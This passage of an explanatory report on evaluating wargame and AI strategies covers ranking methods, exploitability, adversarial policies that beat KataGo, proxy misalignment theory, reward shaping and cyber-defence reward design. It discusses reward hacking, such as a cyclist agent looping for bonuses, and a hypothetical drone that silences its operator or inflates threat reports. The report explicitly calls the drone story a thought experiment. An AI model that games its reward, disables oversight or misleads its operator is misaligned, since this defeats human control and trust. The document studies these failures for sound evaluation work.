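Many pools of strategies are orderly enough that the choice of ranking method doesn't matter. *Game Arena* (2026) reports 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of bluffing and accusation, between language models. The models formed a strict hierarchy, and Elo, several voting methods and a game-theoretic rating all ranked them in the same order. An analyst can check the table of results for cycles before choosing a method.

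### Ratings that ignore duplicates

Balduzzi and colleagues remove the effect of copies with a method called Nash averaging, which treats the table of results as a game. Two evaluators each choose a strategy, or a mix of strategies, and the payoff is the logarithm of the odds that the first evaluator's choice beats the second's. The equilibrium is a mix that no other mix beats on average. If several mixes qualify, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Each strategy's rating is its average payoff against that mix.

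For the fleets, the equilibrium mix puts a third of the weight on each plan, and all three get a rating of zero, which means an even chance of beating the mix. Adding a copy of B to the pool splits B's third between the two copies and leaves every rating at zero. If one plan beat all the others, the mix would consist of that plan alone, and the rest would be rated on their results against it.

Nash averaging can change a ranking a great deal. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players on 54 Atari video games, counting human performance as one player. Average scores had suggested that the best programs were better than people, but under Nash averaging the human tied with them. The equilibrium gives more weight to the games that are hard for the programs, and the collection had few of those.

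Lanctot and colleagues object that this can let a few tasks determine all the ratings, however much data there is, and that the ratings can depend heavily on which players are in the pool. The ratings can also change abruptly. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three strategies form a cycle and the first gradually improves. All three have equal ratings as long as the third has any advantage over the first. Once that advantage is gone, the mix consists of the first strategy alone, and the second's rating drops at once from a 50 per cent chance of winning to about 18 per cent. Whether a military evaluator should let the hardest scenarios dominate the ratings depends on how far the enemy can choose where and how to fight.

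Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat evaluation as an election in which each scenario is a voter that ranks the strategies. A strategy that wins a majority against every rival is a Condorcet winner. Many voting rules always select one if it exists, but Elo may not. In their hypothetical pentathlon, one competitor beats each of the other two in most events, but Elo gives her the same rating as one of them. When a cycle means there is no Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery rule assigns probabilities to the strategies instead of picking a single winner. In the fleet example, it gives each plan a probability of one third, the same mix as before, and adding copies of a plan does not change that mix.

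Voting can combine scenarios scored in different units, such as ships and days, because it uses only the ranking of plans in each scenario. But a ranking does not record margins, so a scenario in which one plan loses one ship and another loses twenty counts the same as a scenario in which they lose one and two.

Nash averaging covers only two-player zero-sum games, but *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends its protection against copied strategies to games with any number of players and any payoffs. In this method, a hypothetical coordinator draws a joint plan for all sides at random, from a probability distribution chosen so that no side would gain by switching to a fixed strategy. A strategy's rating is what a side would gain by switching to it, which is at most zero. The algorithm makes the largest such gain as small as possible, fixes it, and then does the same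 for the next largest.

Another refinement, proposed in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), is to use a separate equilibrium for each context instead of one ranking for all conditions. If plan C beat A only in bad weather, such a method could recommend A in clear weather and a mix of plans in bad weather, while a single overall rating would hide the difference.

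### Worst cases and bad tails

A cautious commander may care less about the average payoff than about the worst one. The worst-case measure, which the maximin rule uses, is a plan's lowest payoff against any opponent. Plans A, B and C all have a worst case of 0.2, and adding copies of an opponent doesn't change these values.

A strategy's worst-case result depends on which opponents are in the pool. Without C, A's worst result would be 0.5. In *Towards Balanced Wargames*, Raj, McKendrick and colleagues (2026) developed attack and defence strategies together in a simulated air-defence battle, where an attack has seven adjustable settings and a defence has fifteen. They played every attack in the current population against every defence, then combined the results for each strategy. The mean and the worst case are both common ways to do this. With 100 strategies on each side, each generation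 takes 10,000 simulations, and the worst case still covers only the opponents that the search has produced so far.

The worst case also ignores how likely each result is. Conditional value at risk, which finance uses for rare large losses and some researchers use to train cyber-defence software, averages the worst few per cent of results. For a payoff X and a tail that contains a share α of the results, it is

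CVaR_α(X) = max over t of { t − E[max(t − X, 0)] / α }

The value of t that gives the maximum is the edge of the tail. Suppose a staff compares three more plans by ships lost, so lower numbers are better.

| Ships lost | Average | Worst case | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| None, but 40 in one battle in 20 | 2.0 | 40 | 40.0 |
| 1, but 40 in one battle in 1,000 | 1.04 | 40 | 1.8 |

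The first two plans tie on the average, and the last two tie on the worst case. The average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes separates the second plan from the others, but it puts the third slightly ahead of the first, even though the third carries a small chance of losing 40 ships.

Averaging over the worst results, however, requires a probability for each result, and an enemy who can cause a rare disaster will cause it often. Estimates are also unreliable, because the worst 5 per cent of 200 simulated battles is only ten battles. When the results come from a pool of opponents, copies of an opponent also distort the measure. With the second copy of B in the fleet pool, the average over the worst half of opponents is 0.35 each for A and B and 0.2 for C.

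### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much a strategy gives away to an opponent who knows it and plays the best response. For a strategy x in a zero-sum game with value v,

exploitability(x) = v − min over y of u(x, y)

The value of the fleet game is 0.5. Plan A has a 0.2 chance of winning against plan C, so its exploitability is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Plans B and C have the same exploitability. A commander who picks among the three plans with equal probability wins half the time whatever the enemy does, because (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.5. This mix therefore has an exploitability of zero.

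Within one game, exploitability ranks strategies in the same order as their worst-case results do. Subtracting the worst-case result from the game's value matters when comparing strategies across games. A badly outnumbered force might be able to guarantee at most a 0.10 chance of winning. A strategy that guarantees 0.08 there is close to the best possible, while one that guarantees 0.30 in an even fight is poor.

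The guarantee applies only before the draw. If the die selects A and the enemy finds out, the enemy can hold the fleet's chance of winning to 0.2, so the mix protects a commander only while the choice stays secret. The mix also fails to exploit a weak opponent. Against an enemy who always uses B, it wins half the time, while A wins 80 per cent of the time.

In games too large for exploitability to be calculated exactly, researchers estimate it by training an opponent to beat the strategy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a fighting game. The researchers freeze the agent, train a second agent against it until the second stops improving, and use the second agent's success rate as the estimate. Agents that had learned in two-player training were mostly harder to exploit than one that had learned in single-player games. Human players could still beat the tested agents fairly consistently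 with simple tactics, such as a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks. The estimate is therefore only a lower bound on exploitability, since another opponent may find a worse weakness.

### Adversaries that beat the strongest Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is far better than any human by ordinary measures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games. This adversary does not play Go well, and amateurs beat it easily, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). Amateurs therefore beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. This is the same kind of cycle as in the fleet example, with more extreme odds.

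Most of the attacks get KataGo to build a ring of stones around an enemy group. KataGo then misjudges how safe the ring is and loses all of it. Researchers call these attacks cyclic because of the ring's shape. People can learn the method and use it without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* First, KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to the program's training, after which it held up well against the original adversary. Second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of an arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. Third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. They then attacked all three with newly trained adversaries. The table gives some results for the first two defences,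 including one figure from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. More search makes KataGo stronger.

| Defended program | Attack | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
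| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from a fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. Training the gift adversary took 6 per cent as much computing as training the program it beat, and training the fresh adversary in the fifth row took less than 5 per cent. The transformer program also lost to ring attacks, so the older type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns by playing copies of itself and may never meet the positions that would expose its mistakes.

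After the nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. An evaluator who averaged over those known attacks, or took the worst of them, would have called it robust. During the rounds, three of the defended versions seemed hard to beat, but the last adversary in the series beat them too. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

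Newer work uses fewer resources to look for weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, which needs no trained attacker and instead searches for a varied set of situations in which an agent plays badly. However, a search that finds no flaws still doesn't prove that the agent has none.

*Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. He had spent months studying the program and played with a two-stone handicap, though some analysts had thought a human might need six. The result is a reason for caution when inferring the size of a gap in strength from ratings, but it is weak evidence about KataGo's exploitability. The handicap changed the game, there were only three games, and Shin would not claim that he could win consistently. The adversaries won without a handicap over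 many games.

### Why a wargame is harder to test

A Go player sees the whole board and has at most 361 points on which to place a stone. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, estimates that a player in a commercial simulation of air and naval warfare can choose among more than ten billion combinations of orders at a time. The player makes about 100,000 decisions in a game, so one side has more than 10^1,000,000 possible sequences of orders.

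Hidden information makes the best response even harder to find. An opponent who can't see the other side's submarines has to choose an action that does well on average across all the places they might be, weighted by how likely the strategy under test was to put them there. A separate best response also has to be found for each strategy, so a fair comparison of ten strategies requires training ten adversaries with equal effort. In Go, the new adversary needed about 500 GPU-days to win over 60 per cent of games at a modest level of search.

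Goodman and colleagues describe a common way to shrink the problem, in which software chooses among prepared scripts such as "take cover" or "patrol with active sonar". This makes planning orders of magnitude faster but less flexible. An exploiter limited to these scripts will miss any weakness that only other actions would expose, so the strategy under test will look safer than it is.

Even an exact exploitability figure applies only to the simulated game. If the fleet simulator is wrong about one pairing, and B actually beats C with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, then C beats A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.6, so its true exploitability is zero. The equal mix wins only (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5)/3 = 0.37 of its battles against C, so its true exploitability is 0.13. The simulated values were 0.3 for C and zero for the mix, so ranking by them would wrongly put the mix ahead of C.

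A wrong payoff does similar damage. If the payoff counts battles won but the campaign depends on how many ships survive, the mix still guarantees half the battles, but an enemy willing to lose battles while sinking many of the winner's ships can ruin the campaign. A real enemy may also have options that the simulator leaves out, such as jamming the radio link that carries orders.

### Judging by the defeat of red teams

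A US defence solicitation on G2Xchange, a contracting-information site, combines two standards. It calls for software that uses self-play to develop strategies for both sides and computes approximate Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies with low exploitability, in large zero-sum games with hidden information. But "the paramount evaluation criterion" is the ability to defeat experienced red teams, the people who play the enemy in an exercise.

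Beating a red team shows only that a strategy does well against a small pool of opponents. Suppose the red team in the fleet example uses B 60 per cent of the time and A and C 20 per cent each. Plan A then wins 62 per cent of its battles, while the equal mix, which is the equilibrium, wins 50 per cent. Software that found the equilibrium would fail to show the "dominant performance" that the solicitation requires, and software that always chose A would look better despite its exploitability of 0.3. The example is unusually unfavourable to the equilibrium strategy because none of the three plans loses to both of the others. In most large games, people make some mistakes that lose against almost anything, and an equilibrium strategy wins more often when they do.

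The sponsors still have good reasons to want human opponents. Calculating exploitability in a wargame takes too much computation, and a red team can test the simulator as well as the strategy, provided that the exercise lets it try moves the software's designers did not foresee. Commanders may also trust a victory over colleagues more than a numerical score. One goal of the solicitation is for commanders to understand why the software recommends a plan, which is hard to achieve if the software selected the plan by a random draw.

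How much such a victory proves depends on the number of games and on the red team's preparation and computing power. If the software wins 14 games out of 20, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 86 per cent. A red team that first meets the software on the day of the test may miss its weaknesses, as Go professionals did when they lost to programs whose blind spot nobody had yet found. A harder test would let the red team study the software for months, query it freely and train a program to exploit it. The solicitation calls for software that runs on a single workstation or a small cluster, but the testers could use more computing power than that to attack it.

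## What optimisation does to an imperfect measure

A program that maximises a score will exploit weaknesses in the score, much as a red team looks for weaknesses in a strategy. The score may correctly rank every plan that a staff would draw up and still rate a disastrous plan highest. This error can go unnoticed because no officer would have proposed that plan, so nobody has checked how it scores.

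Suppose an air wing's commander wants her squadrons to fly many sorties and also keep their aircraft in good repair, but her planning software scores only the sorties. Crews and hangar time are limited, so s units of sorties leave m = 10 − s units of upkeep. Upkeep can fall below zero, which means a backlog of overdue repairs. Her true cost, which the software does not know, is

100 × (2^(−s) + 2^(−m))

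| Sorties (the score) | Upkeep | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 25.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 25.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 100.1 |
| 13 | −3 | 800.0 |

If the wing has always flown between 2 and 5 units of sorties, more sorties have always meant a lower cost, so an analyst who checked the score against the records would find nothing wrong with it. A program that maximises sorties will continue past 5, and at 13 the true cost is 128 times the minimum.

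Random error in a score does less damage. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 plans then has an average score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. For the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. With a wider search, the score overstates the chosen plan's value by more, but the plan is still better on average, unlike in the air wing, where a wider search finds a worse plan.

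### When an omission is costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this must happen. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, she can have more of one attribute only by giving up some of another. She gives a machine a proxy, a payoff that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others, and the machine raises the proxy as far as resources allow.

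They prove in their first theorem that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources for something the proxy counts. In the air wing, the backlog grows until it reaches a physical limit.

How much that matters depends on how low the minimum is. The second theorem gives the condition under which the harm has no limit. For any level of utility u, however low, the machine will end up at or below u if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. Compactness here means that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while the state remains feasible and has utility of at least u.

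The air wing meets the condition because a growing backlog does more and more harm, while extra sorties bring less and less benefit. The condition would fail if one unit of sorties always made up for one unit of upkeep, and the commander would then lose nothing when the software traded one for the other.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. It ends below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers include.

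The theorem applies to a machine that optimises without end. A planner that searches only a little beyond familiar plans may stop while raising the proxy still improves the real outcome, as the wing's software would if it were limited to 5 units of sorties. The model also leaves out the enemy, who could notice the backlog and attack in the week when it was worst.

### Bonuses along the way

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its strategy to raise its total reward, which a reward function assigns step by step. If the only reward comes from winning a long campaign, the program may play for a very long time before its first win gives it anything to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for apparent progress, a practice called reward shaping.

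Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show how adding rewards to speed up learning (shaping) can go wrong. A cyclist loses 1 point for every move and gets 100 for reaching a goal on the right. The designer then adds 3 points for every move to the right. A move to the right now earns 2 points and a move back to the left loses 1, so each round trip earns a point. If later points count as much as earlier ones and there is no time limit, going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, in which a simulated cyclist with a bonus for riding towards its goal rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

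Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus and gave a safe one. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. If the potential rises by 3 with each step to the right, the cyclist gains 3 for moving right and loses 3 for moving left. A round trip costs 2 points, just as it did before the designer added anything.

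The proof is short. Let Q(s, a) be the best total reward an agent can get after taking action a in state s. With the bonus, this becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, subtracting it changes neither the ranking of the actions nor the best strategy. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues also show that, apart from this kind of bonus and rescaling the whole reward, any change to the reward may lead to a worse strategy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

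The ideal potential is the value of the state, meaning the best total reward obtainable from there. Klassen notes that learning then becomes easy, though a designer who knew these values would have little need to train an agent. Pugh's shadow values are estimates of such values. In the two-day war, a designer could credit an airfield attack immediately with the value of the aircraft it destroyed, instead of waiting for the next day's fighting.

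She would have to remove the credit at the end by giving every final state the same potential. If surviving aircraft kept a potential of 1 point each after the last day, she would be adding the terminal value that changed the best plan for day 1 in the earlier calculation.

Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that an agent with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its initial estimate of each state's value. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result to all changes to a reward that leave the best strategies unchanged.

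The practical gain may be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the safe form with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and finds that it speeds up learning only marginally, though it tolerates changes of scale much better. A potential also preserves the best strategy for the original reward, so adding one to the air wing's sortie count would only help the software learn faster a strategy that leads to a disastrous backlog.

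### Five rewards for defending a network

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) tests how the form of a reward affects agents that defend computer networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the work. Most training simulators in this field use dense rewards, which score many states and actions at every step. The paper compares these with sparse rewards, which score only a few outcomes close to the goal.

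The reward in the public code of the Yawning Titan simulator shows what can go wrong with dense rewards. Its terms include a reward of 0.5 for doing nothing, a penalty of 1 for restoring a machine, and a penalty of 1 per compromised machine that applies only when more than 30 per cent of the network is compromised. On these terms alone, a defender with 15 of its 50 machines compromised earns 0.5 per step by doing nothing. Bates and colleagues removed such oddities before testing, so their dense rewards are a favourable version of common practice.

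Yawning Titan is the simpler of their two simulators. They set it up as a line of 2 to 50 machines. The attacker enters at a fixed point, attacks on 90 per cent of steps and never fails. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or, in the main version, place a decoy. The second simulator, MiniCAGE, has 13 machines in three connected subnets. Its attacker takes the shortest path from users' computers, through the enterprise subnet, to an operational server. The defender chooses among 145 actions.

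| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-network bonus (sparse) | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is in the user subnet |
| Disaster penalty (sparse) | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Bonus with penalty (sparse) | both of the above | both of the above |
| Per-machine penalty (dense) | −1 for each compromised machine | not used |
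| Engineered penalty (dense) | −1 for each compromised machine, and charges for actions | the simulator's standard reward |

For each setting, Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents independently and tested each final agent over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They compared agents by counting compromised machines, because total rewards from different reward functions are on different scales. When the attacker moved first in Yawning Titan, for example, agents trained with the clean-network bonus averaged 100 points an episode, while agents trained with the per-machine penalty averaged −493.

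They also counted compromised machines twice in each step, once in the middle and once at the end, and the score uses the larger count. Simulators normally report the state only at the end of a step, so they miss an intrusion if the defender restores the machine in the same step that the attacker takes it. The table gives the average, the average over the worst 5 per cent of episodes (the conditional value at risk), and successful attacks on MiniCAGE's server.

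| Reward | Yawning Titan, mean | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, mean | MiniCAGE, worst 5% | Server hits per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus with penalty | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| Clean-network bonus | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Engineered penalty | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |
| Per-machine penalty | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – | – |
| Disaster penalty | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |

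In Yawning Titan, the two rewards with a bonus for a clean network were clearly best. Repeating the experiment with a different learning algorithm changed the figures but not this result. Even so, the agents left the network far from secure. With 50 machines and the order of moves randomised, the attacker held an average of 18 machines against agents trained on the bonus with penalty, 27 against those trained on the bonus alone and 32 against those trained on the per-machine penalty.

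### Two ways for a reward to fail

The per-machine penalty did badly, although it is almost the same as the evaluation score. If the attacker moves first, a defender that restores the lost machine every time ends each step with a clean network, which is the best result under both the penalty and the bonus. With 50 machines, all 25 agents trained on the bonus found that strategy, but none of the 25 trained on the penalty did. In this case the dense reward described the goal well enough, and the failure occurred during learning.

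The cause of this advantage is less certain. Bates and colleagues attribute it to sparseness, and show that the sign of the rewards, which they changed by adding a constant, does not explain it. But in some of these tests, adding a constant at first had a large effect. They traced this to the algorithm, where errors in estimating large totals crowded out improvements to the strategy. The effect largely disappeared once they separated the estimation from the strategy improvement. The same problem could have held back training with the dense penalties, whose totals are much larger. The main experiments also used the software's default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap.

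The disaster penalty had a different weakness, because a defender that improves has fewer disasters to learn from. In MiniCAGE, agents trained with this penalty lost reward only for hits on the operational server, yet they suffered the most hits, nearly five an episode. Bates and colleagues therefore advise against sparse rewards that depend only on a bad outcome.

MiniCAGE's standard reward distorted the defender's priorities. It deducts 1 point for restoring a machine and 0.1 for each step a user machine is compromised, so a restoration is penalised as much as leaving a user machine compromised for ten steps. Agents trained on this reward spent 57 steps per episode restoring machines in the enterprise subnet and only 16 restoring user machines, although the attacker has to pass through the user machines first. Agents trained with the clean-network bonus spent 3 steps on enterprise machines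 and 63 on user machines. They also restored fewer machines in total, 66 against 86, although their reward didn't penalise restoring.

### Which agent is better?

In MiniCAGE, the agent trained with the clean-network bonus has the fewest compromised machines on average, 1.29 against 1.41 with the standard reward. The difference is small, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap slightly. The standard reward does better on the other two measures. Its worst episodes are milder, and the attacker hits the operational server about 0.03 times an episode, against 0.28 with the bonus.

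The ranking depends on how bad a hit is. Over 100 steps, the agent trained with the bonus has about 12 fewer machine-steps of compromise than the agent trained on the standard reward, but allows 0.25 more hits. The two are therefore equally good if one hit is as bad as about 48 machine-steps. The simulator's reward implies that a hit is as bad as 100 steps of a compromised user machine, or 10 steps of a compromised enterprise machine. Its designers' weights therefore favour the standard-reward agent if the compromised machines are user machines, and the bonus agent if they are enterprise machines. If the server controls a warship's air defences, almost any captain would choose the standard-reward agent.

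On the standard reward, agents trained with it averaged −0.99 per step, those trained with the bonus and penalty −1.01, and those trained with the bonus alone −1.37. Median scores were better for both sparse rewards, at −0.96 and −0.97 against −1.09 for the standard reward, which suggests that agents trained with sparse rewards do better in a typical episode and worse in a bad one. Bates and colleagues think that more tuning might fix this. They also suggest that the best way to protect the server above all else may be to sacrifice the enterprise machines and keep the attacker busy there, which they consider untenable in a real network. That judgment depends on what the network is for, and an operator with one indispensable server could reasonably disagree.

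The claim that sparse rewards lead to lower-risk agents therefore holds in Yawning Titan but not on these measures in MiniCAGE. Bates and colleagues do not claim that sparse rewards are better everywhere. Their simulated attackers do not adapt, and their evaluation score uses information that a real defender would not have. Each episode also starts with a clean network, so the agent begins in the rewarded state. An agent keeping a harbour open would also begin in the rewarded state, but one rewarded only for capturing a harbour might never come across the reward.

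### The head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

An optimising agent may also find a tactic that people have ruled out for reasons the score does not include. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials, in which programs from eight teams fought simulated F-16 duels with guns only. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot five fights to none. It often flew straight at its opponent and fired as the two aircraft closed, a shot that US training rules forbid because it risks a collision.

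The contest counted damage whenever an aircraft held its opponent in a narrow cone ahead of its nose at gun range, so a head-on shot counted as much as one from behind. It also gave the programs the other aircraft's exact position, which made difficult shots easier. The tactic alone isn't enough to infer how Heron rewarded its agent, because a program could have learned it from a reward for winning alone or from one that included a bonus for aiming.

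Whether the tactic was a mistake depends on the value of the aircraft. Take some invented odds. A head-on pass destroys only the enemy with probability 0.60, only the friendly aircraft with probability 0.30, and both, by collision, with probability 0.10. Manoeuvring for a shot from behind destroys only the enemy with probability 0.55 and only the friendly aircraft with probability 0.30, and otherwise both survive. If an enemy aircraft is worth 1 and a friendly one w, the two options are worth

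Head-on: 0.70 − 0.40w

From behind: 0.55 − 0.30w

The head-on pass is better if w is below 1.5. It could be the right choice for a cheap uncrewed aircraft but the wrong one for a piloted F-16. A duel in which the only penalty for a simulated crash is losing that round cannot determine whether the pass is the right choice.

DARPA next put such learned agents in a real aircraft. In its Air Combat Evolution programme, they flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, and in September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The agents now had to obey flight-safety limits and the training rules that human pilots follow. They still flew nose-to-nose engagements, but the teams worked up to these after defensive flying. DARPA reported that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The programme thus dealt with collision mainly by limiting what an agent could do, much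 as a prohibition does in targeting.

### The drone that killed nobody

A better-known story about optimisation in military aviation describes an event that did not happen. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when he refused permission for a strike. After its trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the tower he used to communicate with it.

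Many news outlets reported this as a test result. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The Air Force also denied running one. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone, real or simulated, has behaved.

A payoff can reward a system for silencing its operator. Suppose there are ten missile sites and the operator vetoes attacks on four. If the payoff counts every site destroyed, the system scores 6 by obeying him and 10 by silencing him. If the payoff penalises killing him, the system can still destroy the communications tower he uses, and if it penalises that too, the system can lose contact in other ways. Counting only the strikes he approves would remove the gain from silencing him, since a silent operator approves nothing. But it would give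 the system a reason to influence his approvals, for example by reporting targets as more dangerous than they are.

To learn to attack its operator, an agent would also have to train in a simulator that included him as something the drone could hit, and hitting him would have to raise the score often enough for the agent to repeat it.

### Soldiers under a body count

People also adapt to measures. In Vietnam, the American command had no front line whose movement could show progress, and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wanted something to count. The command used the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, argue that critics of wartime measures worry too much about how informative the measures are and too little about what they encourage soldiers to do.

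In Blanken and Lepore's model, a political leadership cannot observe success directly, but its military can see conditions on the ground. The military is either aligned, and pursues the leadership's real goal whatever the measure, or measure-driven, and pursues the measure. Blanken and Lepore assume that neither type is lazy, so the two differ only in where they direct their effort.

In the paper's example, the enemy is weak or strong, and the military can attack directly or indirectly. Against a weak enemy, a direct attack is worth 20 to the leadership and an indirect one 0. Against a strong enemy, a direct attack is worth 2 and an indirect one 5. The leadership will end the war once it is sure of a value of at least 10. The table shows what a measure-driven military does under three possible measures.

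| | Enemy weak | Reading | Enemy strong | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 1 | direct attack (20) | 1 | indirect attack (5) | 1 |
| Measure 2 | indirect attack (0) | 1 | direct attack (2) | 2 |
| Measure 3 | direct attack (20) | 2 | either (2 or 5) | 1 |

Measure 1 produces the right attack every time but always gives the same reading, so the leadership never learns that it has won. Measure 2 shows exactly how strong the enemy is but produces the wrong attack every time. Measure 3 is a compromise that works when the enemy is weak. A measure can be perfect for guiding behaviour and very bad for informing leaders, or the reverse, because leaders learn from its level while soldiers respond to how their actions change that level.

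Blanken and Lepore consider a leadership that has a measure-driven military but thinks it may have an aligned one. They show that the leadership will invest too much in the measure's information and too little in its incentives. Under fairly mild assumptions about the measure, the leadership will also be too optimistic, because a high reading from an aligned military would mean real success, and it gives some weight to the possibility that its military is aligned.

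They see both errors in Vietnam. Officers served short tours and earned promotions and medals for kills, although the aim was a stable government with popular support. General Westmoreland commended the 11th Infantry Brigade for killing 128 enemy at My Lai, but the dead were civilians. According to official figures, by December 1966 the enemy was losing men faster than it could replace them, and in November 1967 Westmoreland publicly expressed confidence in victory.

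Blanken and Lepore use the Second World War as their contrasting case. American conscripts served for the duration and would go home when the war was won, so their aim matched the government's. This account is too neat, because Allied headquarters stood by its inflated count of the Bismarck Sea convoy, and bomber and fighter crews had their own reasons to overstate results. The two wars illustrate the model but do not test it, since Blanken and Lepore assigned each war its type after the fact. They also leave false reporting out of the model, although they acknowledge that many body counts were probably inflated.

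A learning agent is built to maximise a measure, and its designer knows this, so she has no excuse for repeating the leadership's mistake by taking a high total reward as proof of a good defence. Professional standards may restrain people when a measure rewards something terrible, and some soldiers at My Lai refused to fire. A program has no such restraint unless someone builds it in. However, soldiers can inflate a body count by writing down a larger number, while a simulated defender can falsify its score only if a fault in the simulator allows it.

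### What designers can do

The easiest remedy is to keep the reward simple. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) collected advice from a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. They recommend sparse rewards tied to the goal, provided that the agent can reach the rewarded states during training. If it can't, they suggest starting with small networks and moving to larger ones. They also ask designers to justify each reward term by the defender's actual purpose. Most of the experimental support comes from the study by Bates and colleagues, and it is not independent because two of that study's three authors also helped write the advice.

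A simple reward can still omit something important, as the clean-network bonus omitted the server's special importance. This is a reason to evaluate an agent by something other than its reward. Hicks and colleagues recommend counting events in the simulated system, such as which machines the attacker reached and how. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The MiniCAGE results support their recommendation, because the hits on the server show up in a count of events but not in the average number of compromised machines.

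An evaluation score stays independent of the reward function only while nobody optimises for it. If a designer tries forty reward functions and keeps the one with the best evaluation score, the designer is optimising that score, and the chosen design may perform badly on anything the score omits. One safeguard is to hold back some scenarios and measures until the design is final.

Designers can also change the objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the person updates the proxy at regular intervals based on the current state, the machine can produce value for her even under adversarial assumptions. In the air wing, the commander would see upkeep falling and add it to the score before the backlog began. The result is theoretical and requires someone who can observe the neglected attribute in time to react. They also propose a reward that refers to the whole state, for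 instance by penalising large side effects. That is harder to apply in a war, where large effects are often the purpose and the enemy causes many of the changes.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A different approach is for the machine to treat the reward it receives as a clue to what its designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name inverse reward design. They assume that a designer with true values w is more likely to write down a reward r if r leads to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. The probability is proportional to

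e^(βV(r, w))

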